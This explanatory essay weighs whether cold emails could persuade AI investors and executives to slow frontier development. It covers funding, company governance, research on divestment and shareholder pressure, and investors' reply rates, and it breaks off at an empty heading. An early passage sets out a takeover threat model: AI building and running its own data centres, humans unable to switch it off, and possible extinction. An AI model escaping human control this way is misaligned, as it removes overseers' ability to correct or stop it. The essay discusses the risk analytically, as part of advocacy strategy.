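# Cold Outreach to AI Investors and Executives About Existential Risk

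## What the proposal is and who would receive the messages

Cold outreach means contacting someone who does not know the sender and has not asked to hear from them. Salespeople, job seekers and founders looking for money routinely do it, mostly by email. Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction propose contacting the investors who fund the leading AI companies and the executives who run them in the same way. The sender would explain the danger and might ask the recipient to slow development or refuse to invest. The usual alternative is a warm introduction, in which someone the recipient trusts makes the contact.

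Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Its possible sources include asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models.

The worry is that frontier AI could escape human control. AI systems already write code and help design chips, so each generation speeds up the making of the next. The companies are racing, and a company that leaves more of the work to AI moves faster, so people gradually drop out of the process. At some point AI might be able to build and run its own data centres without human help. People could then no longer switch it off, and their survival would depend on the actions of a system they do not understand. It could drive humans extinct without hating them, as humans have unintentionally done to many species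 by putting the land to other uses.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, gave largely the same account in 2026 on the podcast Manifold, after saying that nobody knows how the future will unfold. Many specialists disagree with him. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in April 2026, most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. The newspaper cites no survey for this, and Tallinn's argument is about systems that do not exist yet rather than imminent danger. Still, a recipient who shares those experts' view would have to accept the premise before any request made sense to them.

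### Who supplies the money

The largest sums come from other technology companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spring funding round included $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. These three companies supplied about nine tenths of the $122 billion, although $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

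Anthropic has a similar pair of backers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts Amazon's holding at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, with a joint paper gain of roughly $260 billion on about $51 billion invested. Both also supply Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee. An Amazon executive who opened a letter about extinction would have to weigh this business as well as the shares, and the shares might not matter most.

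Venture investors are people or funds that buy shares in young private companies. Most of a venture fund's money belongs to its limited partners, typically pension funds, university endowments, foundations and rich families, who commit it for years and let the fund's managers choose the companies. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* collects press estimates that ICONIQ Capital holds about $17 billion of Anthropic and that Menlo Ventures, which had invested about $1 billion, holds more than $14 billion. A list of recipients would have to rely on estimates like these, because Anthropic's prospectus names holders of less than 5% only if they are selling.

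Sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of a state, take part in the same rounds. Singapore's GIC has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic. MGX of Abu Dhabi co-led OpenAI's spring round with SoftBank and other investors, including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and accounts that the asset manager T. Rowe Price advises, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI closes $122B, scales compute strategy across clouds and chips*. Humain, a Saudi AI company, put $3 billion into a $20 billion round at Elon Musk's xAI, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

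Public shareholders are the newest group. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) reports that a private sale of $26 billion in shares to seven technology companies brought total proceeds to about $119.5 billion. The share price valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion. OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*, so its owners remain a smaller group of institutions and rich individuals.

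### Who decides

The chief executive of a frontier developer sets its course. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Shareholders normally elect the board, but their shares may carry few votes or none, so even a large investor may have no say in what the developer does. Research leads run the teams that train and test the models, and have some informal power because their employer would struggle to replace them.

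Anthropic is the best documented case because it had to disclose how it is controlled in order to list its shares. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes most of the directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The big business partners hold mostly non-voting shares, so Amazon and Google have little voting power despite owning 28% of the company.

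Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the special share, and that the trust is meant to have five trustees. That makes twelve people who together control the general shareholder vote and the choice of most of the board. Fewer people may have the final say, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and the employees together overrule the trust.

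Tallinn cautiously gave his impression of the other companies on Manifold. He thought OpenAI was probably "mostly a Sam show", referring to chief executive Sam Altman, but said he had little view of it from outside. He thought Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had to spend much of his effort on Google's internal politics. Anthropic seemed to him the most consensus-based of them. If he is right, persuading Altman might be enough to change OpenAI's course, while Hassabis, even if persuaded, would still have to win over his superiors at Google.

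### The case for writing to them

In the same interview, Tallinn quoted a friend's saying that the people who will decide the future of the world would fit in an elevator. The conversation had just touched on the presidents of the United States and China, so the group may include heads of state, and Tallinn considers the US government more powerful than the AI companies. But twelve people at Anthropic would also fit in a large elevator. The proposal attracts people because persuading a few dozen people might be enough, while most campaigns for political change have to move millions of voters.

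Investors and executives are also reachable, at least in principle. Business email addresses are often public or easy to guess. Emails are almost free to send, and a sender who gets no reply has lost only an afternoon. PauseAI's *Email builder*, from a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, produces a ready-made letter to people in power about the existential threat of AI. It advises senders to read up on the recipient, explain why they personally care and mention recent news. The wording suits politicians (there is a blank for the name of the country), but a sender could adapt it for a fund manager in a few minutes.

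That small downside has to be weighed against the chance of winning one very valuable convert. In a discussion attached to *Letter to Heads of AI labs*, one participant argues that the head of an AI company could do a great deal by giving up the company and working full time to convince everyone they know that extinction is coming. They could then try to convince the public, and later run for office in the United States to win a pause. The participant admits to having no detailed plan for this. A chief executive who resigns would also keep their fame and contacts but hand the company to a successor who may not share the worry, a drawback the participant does not address.

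Supporters of writing to many people also argue, more modestly, that nobody can tell in advance which readers will matter, and that a reader who does nothing else could still tell colleagues and friends about the message.

The proposal runs against the AI safety movement's current direction. For about a decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on getting elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Since 2025, several groups have turned to online video and the general public instead. Tallinn has made a similar turn because talking to legislators had achieved little with the present US administration, but he still suspected that sufficiently intense conviction among either elites or the public would probably be enough to bring about a pause. After the decade of elite persuasion, many of the intended recipients of cold outreach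 have already heard the argument, some of them from people they employ.

### Four conditions

For a message to reduce the risk, four things must all hold:

1. The recipient reads the message.
2. The argument moves the reader.
3. The reader has the power to act.
4. Other people do not cancel the act.

Because all four must hold, their probabilities multiply. Write *r* for the chance that the recipient reads the message, *m* for the chance that the argument moves someone who has read it, *a* for the chance that a reader so moved has the power to act and uses it, and *u* for the chance that the act then survives what others do. The chance that one message works is

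*P* = *r* × *m* × *a* × *u*.

If each of the four factors were one in ten, a figure chosen only for illustration, the result would be one in 10,000. A subject line that got every message read would only improve this to one in 1,000. The factors are also linked. A junior partner at a small fund is probably easier to reach than the chief executive of OpenAI but can change much less, so multiplying the partner's reply rate by the chief executive's power would be a mistake.

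Fundraising advice gives some reason to doubt that recipients would read the messages. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* warns charities that cold emails are the way to ruin their chances with employees of frontier developers, who may soon have very large sums to give away, and that charities should reach them through evaluators and donors they already trust. The warning is about requests for money, and someone who wants nothing for themselves may get a better hearing. But the messages arrive in the same inboxes, and a busy recipient may stop reading before noticing the difference.

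The second condition applies differently to executives and investors. Tallinn recalled that both Hassabis and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for some kind of slowdown at Davos in January 2026. A letter saying that AI is dangerous would tell them nothing new, and they must have reasons to keep building other than ignorance of the argument. An investor who works mostly on revenue and valuations may know much less about the argument, so a letter could have more effect.

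Even an investor who takes the risk seriously and knows a company's leaders may lack the power to act. Steve Hsu, the host of Manifold, asked Tallinn whether he had played a part in Anthropic's decision to hold back the release of its Mythos model. Hsu believed that Tallinn had a stake worth billions of dollars and was a board observer, who may attend board meetings but not vote. Tallinn said he had not been directly involved, because each stakeholder had less say as Anthropic grew and it was hard even to follow events from outside the San Francisco area. He has worried about the risk for about seventeen years and knows the people in charge. If a stranger persuaded another early investor, that investor would at best be in the same position.

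The race argument applies to the last condition. It is the claim that a company which stops alone only hands the lead to a less careful rival. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Investors face a similar problem with capital replacement, the share of a withdrawn investment that other investors supply instead. Orders for Anthropic's shares came to nearly seven times the number on offer, according to Hindustan Times, so other investors would quickly have replaced a fund that declined on grounds of conscience. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand before the sale.

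Money that investors withhold is not always fully replaced. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* reports that OpenAI's autumn round had brought in $15 billion by mid-November, half of the $30 billion it first sought. Nairametrics links the smaller target to doubts about whether spending on AI infrastructure can last, not to fear of extinction. So investors did hold money back from a frontier developer, but many did so at once and for financial reasons. Tallinn also thinks one company's restraint could spread, because holding back a model may ease the pressure on others to rush.

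### What evidence exists

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of cold outreach to AI investors or executives about existential risk. A researcher could run one with investors by writing to a random half of a long list and comparing what the two halves did afterwards. This would hardly work with chief executives, because there are too few of them for random assignment to reliably produce two similar groups.

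In the closest experiments, researchers emailed investors about start-ups and counted the replies. These experiments bear only on the first condition, and the emails offered a chance of profit, which a warning about extinction does not. Campaigners have also briefed lawmakers on AI risk in person and recorded how many then supported them publicly. The results are some evidence of whether the argument persuades people, though listening to petitioners is part of a lawmaker's job, unlike a fund manager's. The histories of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic include cases of one person changing another's mind, but people tell those stories because something came of them, and the letters that had no effect left no record. The pauses and withheld models of 2026 bear on the third and fourth conditions because they show which pressures a developer has given way to.

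## Choosing the recipient and the request

The sender's choice of recipient and request largely determines whether a persuaded reader can act and whether other people then cancel out that action. The economist Albert Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, wrote that people who think an organisation is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. An investor exits by refusing to buy shares or by selling them, and uses voice by asking questions, voting or bargaining over terms. Executives and employees can similarly resign or stay and argue.

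A sender could ask a recipient to do one or more of these things:

- decline a funding round, or sell shares they already hold
- demand safety terms, such as outside testing of models before release, as a condition of investing
- file a shareholder proposal, which puts a resolution to a vote at the company's annual meeting
- make a conditional commitment, a public promise to slow or stop if named rivals do the same
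- speak publicly about the danger
- give money to safety work
- introduce the sender to someone with more power.

Some requests are much harder for the recipient to grant than others. Making an introduction takes a few minutes, and the next person then gets a message through someone they know instead of from a stranger. A fund manager who declines to invest in a funding round may give up hundreds of millions of dollars in profit and have to explain this to the fund's investors.

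### Investors in private companies

Someone investing their own money in a young company can decline without anyone's permission. A partner at a venture firm usually has to persuade the other partners before investing, but can often stop a deal by not advocating for it. Early investors also deal directly with the founders, and may get a board seat, regular reports and a veto over certain decisions, such as a sale of the company. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) recounts that Anthropic raised $124 million in its first round, in May 2021, and still had only about 40 people a year later. At a company that small, an investor who wanted a safety term could have raised it with the founders in person.

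Today's frontier developers are past that stage. An early investor who still holds shares in one has little formal power left, as Tallinn's experience at Anthropic suggests, but probably knows the founders well enough to arrange an introduction. Requests for safety terms suit investors who are looking at new companies, including those started by researchers who have left a frontier developer. Such an investor could also publish their concerns before investing, because an investment looks like an endorsement and shareholders find it awkward to criticise a company later. In November 2023 more than thirty venture firms signed voluntary commitments on responsible AI drafted by the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs, but these did not oblige them to turn down companies that were trying to build dangerous systems.

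In a large round, the lead investor negotiates the price and terms, and the other investors mostly accept them or stay out. The lead, unlike a small participant, can therefore write a safety condition into the deal. The lead needs its own investment committee and the company to agree, so its leverage depends on how badly the company needs the money.

OpenAI needed investors' money more than expected in its autumn round. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company cut its target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026), SoftBank and MGX were among the existing investors in talks about the round. A letter to someone at either firm would be better timed than one to a fund that was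 competing to buy Anthropic's shares. Still, investors with leverage can use it to seek a lower price or a safety condition, and the evidence so far suggests that OpenAI's investors used it to lower the price.

Limited partners are further from the decision, and in many places they could lose their protection against the fund's debts by helping to run it. A limited partner can decline to invest in the manager's next fund, ask how the manager weighs the risk of extinction, or negotiate a side letter that keeps its money out of certain companies. A side letter will rarely reduce what a company receives, because the manager can fill the gap with other partners' money. At a pension fund or a university endowment, even these steps usually need a committee's approval. The most useful request is probably for the limited partner to ask the manager about extinction risk, since asking takes little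 effort and a manager who wants to raise another fund has a reason to answer.

### Corporate backers

A developer would find the chips and data centres it gets from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia harder to replace than their cash. These backers already attach conditions to their support. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A contract could similarly make an instalment depend on an outside safety test.

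No single executive could insist on this. A contract worth tens of billions of dollars needs approval from the chief executive and normally the board, and both would ask why the company should slow down one of its best customers. Google also trains frontier models itself, so Anthropic might see a safety condition from Google as an attempt to hold back a rival. The executive who manages the partnership could put a safety clause on the agenda for the next contract, which is a more realistic request than cancelling the current one.

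### What a withdrawal costs the company

Suppose a message does persuade an investor to exit. The effect on the company depends on capital replacement, and a small example with invented numbers shows how much. Assume that the investor withdraws *W* = $50 million from an oversubscribed round, meaning one with more orders than shares, and that other investors replace a share *c* = 95% of it. The company loses

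*L* = *W* × (1 − *c*) = $50 million × 0.05 = $2.5 million.

Nobody appears to have measured *c* for a frontier developer, so the table below varies it. The percentages in the first column and the $50 million are assumptions, and the losses follow from them. The only reported figures are the sizes of Anthropic's first funding round and its May 2026 round, which come from Financial Express.

| Replacement (assumed) | Loss to the company on an assumed $50 million withdrawal | Loss as a share of a $124 million round | Loss as a share of a $65 billion round |
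|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | nothing | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | $0.5 million | 0.4% | 0.0008% |
| 95% | $2.5 million | 2% | 0.004% |
| 80% | $10 million | 8% | 0.015% |
| 50% | $25 million | 20% | 0.04% |
| 0% | $50 million | 40% | 0.08% |

In 2021, an investor of this size could have mattered if replacements were scarce. By 2026 the replacement rate hardly matters, because even the whole $50 million is less than a thousandth of the round. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due within twelve months. At about $8 million an hour, a loss of $2.5 million equals about nineteen minutes of those commitments.

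Other investors may also demand a lower price before they step in. In the May 2026 round, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so the new investors got about 6.7% of the company if that valuation included their money. If a withdrawal had lowered the valuation by 1%, Anthropic could have raised the same $65 billion by giving up about 6.8%. The existing shareholders would have been slightly poorer, and the company would have trained the same models.

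A replacement rate of 95% is also too high for some rounds. In one like OpenAI's autumn round, if another investor refused, most of that money might not be replaced. An investor's public explanation is even harder to offset. Another fund can supply the $50 million, but it cannot undo a newspaper story about a well-known investor who turned down the shares because they feared extinction. A sender who asks an investor to exit should therefore also ask for a public statement.

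Because of these numbers, some investors who fear extinction buy the shares anyway and give the profits to safety work. At 95% replacement, refusing to invest $50 million deprives the developer of $2.5 million and costs the investor the whole profit. Critics reply that investing lends the company respectability and gives the investor a motive to think well of it. They also point out that the profits can arrive too late, because an investor usually cannot sell shares in a private company for years. Even after a company lists, existing holders may be able to sell only gradually. According to The Tech Portal, most of Anthropic's existing holders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell all their shares, and the founders and holders of more than 0.5% must wait up to a year.

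### Whether divestment changes companies

Economists have studied a more general version of the same question. When conscientious investors sell a company's shares, the buyers want a somewhat higher expected return for holding more of that company than they otherwise would. This raises the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer to attract money, which should make it build less.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, worked out how large the rise in the cost of capital would be. In their model, it depends on how much of all invested wealth the sellers own, how much of the market consists of the companies they avoid, and how closely those companies' shares move with the rest of the market. If the shares move closely together, they are near substitutes, so buyers need little inducement to hold more of the unpopular ones. Using US figures,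 the two economists found that the effect was too small to change what companies invest in. Conscientious investors would have to own over 80% of all investable wealth to move the cost of capital by more than 1%. Berk and van Binsbergen concluded that such investors should buy shares and use their rights of control.

An older study, *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999), reached a similar conclusion. It found that the boycott of South Africa under apartheid, perhaps the best-known divestment campaign, had little visible effect on the share prices of companies that did business there.

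Later work disputes the size of the effect. *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Gong Cheng, Eric Jondeau and colleagues, 2023) models a market in which many shareholders are index funds that do not buy more when a share becomes cheap, and finds that the share prices of the most polluting companies fall a great deal. *Can Finance Save the World?* (Daniel Green and Boris Vallee, 2022) studies banks that stopped lending to coal companies. Companies that depended on those banks borrowed less and were more likely to close coal plants, which suggests that exit works better when many lenders leave together and few alternatives remain.

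Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue (2022) found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that heavily polluting companies became more polluting when capital grew more expensive, presumably because cleaner methods need investment up front and a company short of cash keeps using its existing ones. A frontier developer under financial pressure might likewise cut safety research before it cut work on its next model. Nobody has tested this, and it is hardly pressing for a company with more than $130 billion in the bank, but for a smaller or weaker developer it would be a serious objection to exit.

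Exit looks even weaker against frontier developers than against coal companies. Coal is a mature business with modest returns, so a slightly higher cost of capital can decide whether a plant stays open. Investors in frontier AI hope to multiply their money, and a percentage point more or less would not change their decisions.

### Whether shareholder pressure works

The best-known study of voice is *Active Ownership* by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li (2015). It uses the private records of a large institutional investor that pressed 613 US public companies on environmental, social and governance matters between 1999 and 2009. Of the investor's 2,152 attempts, 18% succeeded, typically after two or three rounds of contact and about a year and a half. Companies that cared about their reputation and could afford the change were more likely to agree. On environmental and social matters,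 it also helped if several investors acted together.

A cold message probably has a lower chance of success than the study's 18% rate. The investor in the study owned the shares and chose the targets, whereas a stranger must first persuade an investor to make the request. The investor's own staff also judged what counted as success. Most of the requests were compatible with the company's business. Share prices rose after the successful attempts, so many of these changes probably cost shareholders nothing, but delaying a frontier model would cost them a lot.

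Investors who say they care about a company's effects on the world may not try to change them. In *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, Davidson Heath, Daniele Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) found that socially responsible funds picked companies with better conduct but did not measurably improve that conduct, and seldom filed shareholder proposals.

In theory, voice can be powerful if enough shareholders care even a little. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares it with exit in a model. A shareholder who owns a tiny part of a polluting company pays only a tiny part of the cost of cleaning it up, so even a weak conscience is enough to make them vote for the clean-up. If most shareholders are like this, the vote passes and the company complies. Exit does worse in that case, because selfish investors buy the shares that the others sell. If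 most shareholders are entirely selfish, the vote fails and exit works better.

The argument assumes that the company does what most of its shareholders vote for. This happened at the oil company ExxonMobil in 2021, when the investment firm Engine No. 1 won three board seats with only about 0.02% of the shares because large fund managers backed its candidates. An investor could not win board seats this way at Anthropic or OpenAI.

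### Public shareholders

Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for private individuals, so many of the new shareholders are ordinary savers. They can sell whenever they like, but the founders outvote them through a special share.

That applies to shareholder proposals and, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, to the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes an exception. If most of the founders cannot agree how to use the share, its votes are split the same way as those of the publicly traded shares. In principle, a campaign that divided the founders could therefore let a majority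 of public shareholders carry a resolution, although a sender who could persuade several founders would hardly need those shareholders.

A shareholder proposal that loses still gets publicity, and almost anyone can file one. Under rules the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2020, a shareholder must have held $25,000 of shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at the listing could therefore file in November 2027 at the earliest, unless the rules change first. The commission put them on its list for revision in 2025.

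The corporate backers may be better targets for a shareholder proposal. The founders of Alphabet, Google's parent, control about half of its votes, but Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia give each share one vote. A proposal that asked Microsoft to put safety conditions in its contracts with developers would face a genuine vote, though the board could normally ignore the result. In February 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, asked Apple's shareholders to support a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal lost, with about 37% of the votes. A proposal to limit frontier training, which is a much larger demand, would surely have received fewer.

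The natural recipients for proposals like these are the people who run the voting policies of large fund managers. Index funds cannot easily sell a company in their index, so their managers have to influence it as shareholders instead. Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100 after fifteen trading days, according to The Tech Portal. A letter could ask these managers to change how they vote on AI proposals at every company they hold.

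Shareholders may also be able to sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Delaware law requires such companies to balance their shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. Shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company may sue the directors for failing to do so. If the company is listed, $20 million of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. At the offer price, about 240,000 Anthropic shares would be enough. A suit would be harder to win than to bring, because the law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision that some reasonable person might approve of.

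*OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not rush to list its shares. By December the plan was to list in the first half of 2027. Once the shares trade, outside shareholders will probably have as little say as those at Anthropic. When OpenAI reorganised itself in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and replace every director of the business. OpenAI's *Built to Benefit Everyone* (2025) put the foundation's stake at about 26%, but the foundation's control does not depend on the size of its stake.

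The structures that stop shareholders from demanding speed also stop them from demanding caution. On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He meant pressure to cut corners, but shareholders who worry about safety have no more votes than those who want profit.

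### Board members and observers

A single director can question the executives, inspect the company's records, put an objection in the minutes or resign in public, but anything else takes a majority. Directors with a specific responsibility for safety are obvious recipients. According to KSL, the members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A sender could ask them which test result would make the committee recommend a halt. That question fits their job, and they could raise it at the next meeting.

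The OpenAI Foundation has a small safety and security committee that can order the company to hold back a model, which no outside investor can do. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured this power as part of the 2025 reorganisation. To use it, the committee would need evidence about a particular model, which a general letter about extinction does not contain.

A board observer can read many of the board papers and speak in meetings, but the company can usually ask them to leave the room for confidential matters. The most a sender can sensibly ask of an observer is to raise a question or pass a message to a director.

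OpenAI's board used its formal power against the wishes of almost everyone else on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The investors had no vote because a non-profit controlled the company. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Investors pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital, a venture firm that had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, joined Microsoft and others in urging the board to reverse its decision. Reuters reported on 20 November that some investors were exploring legal action against the directors. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested early, wrote in The Information that by misapplying effective altruism, a movement that gives great weight to existential risk, the directors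 could have set back the benefits of AI. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employee who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

The investors won without a vote, but they probably could not have won without the employees, many of whom also stood to make money from the share sale. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, so it would be wrong to say the investors chose profit over safety. Even so, they acted quickly and together to protect the person on whom the value of their shares depended. Anyone who writes to an investor asking them to press for caution is asking them to use the same leverage against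 the value of their own shares.

### Chief executives and senior researchers

A chief executive can give a speech, delay a release, move staff to safety work or announce a conditional commitment without asking many people. But a long halt to frontier training needs the board's support and conflicts with contracts. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has promised about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and it would owe most of that even if it trained nothing. Its cash would cover the payments due within a year almost twice over, so a pause of a few months would not bankrupt it, though a permanent stop might.

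A conditional commitment to pause suits a chief executive best because it directly addresses the race argument. The executive is bound only if rivals make the same promise, and so gives up little by going first. Several companies made roughly this kind of promise in 2026, so a new letter would have to ask for something more definite, such as the names of the rivals, a test that would trigger the pause, and someone outside the company to check.

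Some campaigners want a chief executive to close the company and state publicly that its product could kill everyone. They argue that governments would find this much harder to ignore than another warning from someone who keeps building. Closing would also end the company's safety research, and sceptics might say that a struggling business was using safety as an excuse, though this would be hard to say of Anthropic, which investors value at well over a trillion dollars. The chief executive would also need the board's support, and would be asking thousands of colleagues to give up their jobs and most of their wealth because of an argument that many of them have already heard and rejected.

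The founders of Anthropic could also give money. According to Lichtenberg, each holds about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. At the offer price, that comes to about $16 billion per founder, far more than any investor in the worked example could withhold. Safety work would compete with every other cause for this money, and the warning against cold emails that ask for money fully applies here.

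Senior researchers can refuse a project, resign or speak publicly on their own authority, though speaking has sometimes carried a financial risk. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI had made departing employees agree not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company then dropped the practice. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has protected frontier developers' safety staff when they report a catastrophic danger, but it does not protect a researcher who simply tells a journalist that the whole enterprise is reckless.

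Researchers have much more influence when they act together, as the letter of November 2023 showed. Anthropic's employees also have a class of shares with votes on a narrow set of issues, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But a stranger cannot organise several hundred employees by email. A single researcher who found a message convincing could instead show it to their manager, who might read it because it came from someone on their team.

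## Getting an answer to an unsolicited message

Senders can rarely see whether anyone has read their message, so researchers count replies instead. This understates readership because many people read an email and do nothing. The most useful count is of interested replies, which invite a next step such as a call or more material, and it excludes polite refusals.

### What investors do with a cold pitch

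The largest experiment on cold emails to investors was designed to measure discrimination. In *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2019) invented 50 start-ups and sent about 80,000 emails about them to 28,433 investors between 30 October and 16 November 2018. They chose the sender's name at random to suggest a man or a woman and a white or an Asian founder. About 30% of the investors were venture investors, and the rest were angels, who put their own money into young companies. Each investor got between one and four emails, each about a different start-up. Women's names drew 9% more interested replies than men's, and Asian names drew 6% more than white ones.

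Gornall and Strebulaev tried to get as many replies as possible, because a very low reply rate would have hidden any difference between the names. Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia drafted the pitches, professional investors commented on them, and the economists discarded the poorly rated ones. All the founders claimed to be graduate students at prestigious American universities. The economists matched investors with start-ups in industries those investors had backed before. The paper's sample email, about 150 words long, introduces the founder, describes the product and offers to send a pitch deck, a short slide presentation about the company.

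| What the investor did | Emails | Share of all emails |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the pitch deck | 2,095 | 2.6% |
| Referred the founder to someone else | 650 | 0.8% |
| Asked follow-up questions | 476 | 0.6% |
| Proposed a phone or video call | 397 | 0.5% |
| Proposed a meeting in person | 152 | 0.2% |
| Showed interest of any kind | 3,407 | 4.3% |
| Declined | 1,966 | 2.5% |
| Replied at all | 5,188 | 6.5% |

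Some emails count in several rows, for instance when an investor declined but forwarded the pitch to a colleague.

Some pitches did much better than others. Investors answered 14% of the emails for the best tenth of the start-ups, and venture investors answered 18%. These figures include refusals, many of which came from people who invested only in other industries, regions or stages.

Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that spam filters also blocked about a quarter of the emails. Investors answered 9.0% of the first 4,000 but only 5.3% of the final 4,000. If that estimate is right, investors answered 6.5% of all the emails sent but about 8.7% of those that reached them (6.5% ÷ 0.75).

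The experiment is also eight years old. Language models can now write a polished pitch for each of several thousand recipients, so investors probably get more well-written cold emails than they did in 2018 and may answer a smaller share of them.

### Why a warning should do worse

Reading pitches is part of an investor's job, but hardly anyone at a venture firm has the job of reading warnings about extinction. The 885 venture investors surveyed in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) reported spending 22 hours of a 55-hour week on networking and looking for deals.

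A pitch also offers the reader a possible gain for almost no effort. The firms in the survey considered about 100 companies for each one they invested in. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an investment is worth $1 million on average to the partner who finds it. A pitch with a one-in-100 chance of leading to an investment is then worth about $10,000 to that partner, who can drop the company at any later stage. A partner who reads a plea to forgo an investment spends time on it and, if persuaded, also loses the money the investment was expected to make.

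Answering a warning in writing also carries a risk that answering a pitch does not. If a fund manager admits to sharing the worry and then invests anyway, journalists, and perhaps a plaintiff's lawyer, can quote the reply.

On the other hand, a warning stands out among a hundred pitches, and an investor who already has private doubts might be glad to discuss them with an outsider. The 4.3% rate of interested replies is therefore a plausible upper limit for an average warning, but no experiment has established this.

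### Favours and introductions

Gompers and colleagues recruited all their respondents by email. Their survey had up to 71 questions and took about half an hour, and the only reward was an early look at the results. About 7% of the members of an American trade association for venture investors answered, as did 4% of the people whose details came from a commercial database. Some investors will evidently help a stranger, at least if that person is a well-known professor.

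People with a connection to the researchers responded to the same request at roughly three to nine times the rate of people in the database. Professors at three business schools wrote to their own graduates, and the response rate was 37% at Chicago, 24% at Stanford and 19% at Harvard. It was 35% among alumni of the Kauffman Fellows, a selective training programme for venture investors with which the researchers also had ties. The comparison is imperfect because some of the database addresses may have been out of date and many of the people listed worked outside the United States.

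The survey also covered how the firms had found the companies they invested in over the previous year. On average, 31% of the deals came through professional contacts, 20% from other investors and 8% from companies the firm already owned, while the firms found 28% through their own searches. Only 10% began with an approach from the company's own management, and the share was 7% among firms that invest only at later stages, which is when most of the money in today's frontier developers came in. These shares show that investors mostly act on what people they know tell them, but they do not give the success rate of a cold approach, because nobody counted how many companies tried each route.

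### Letters that ask investors to explain themselves

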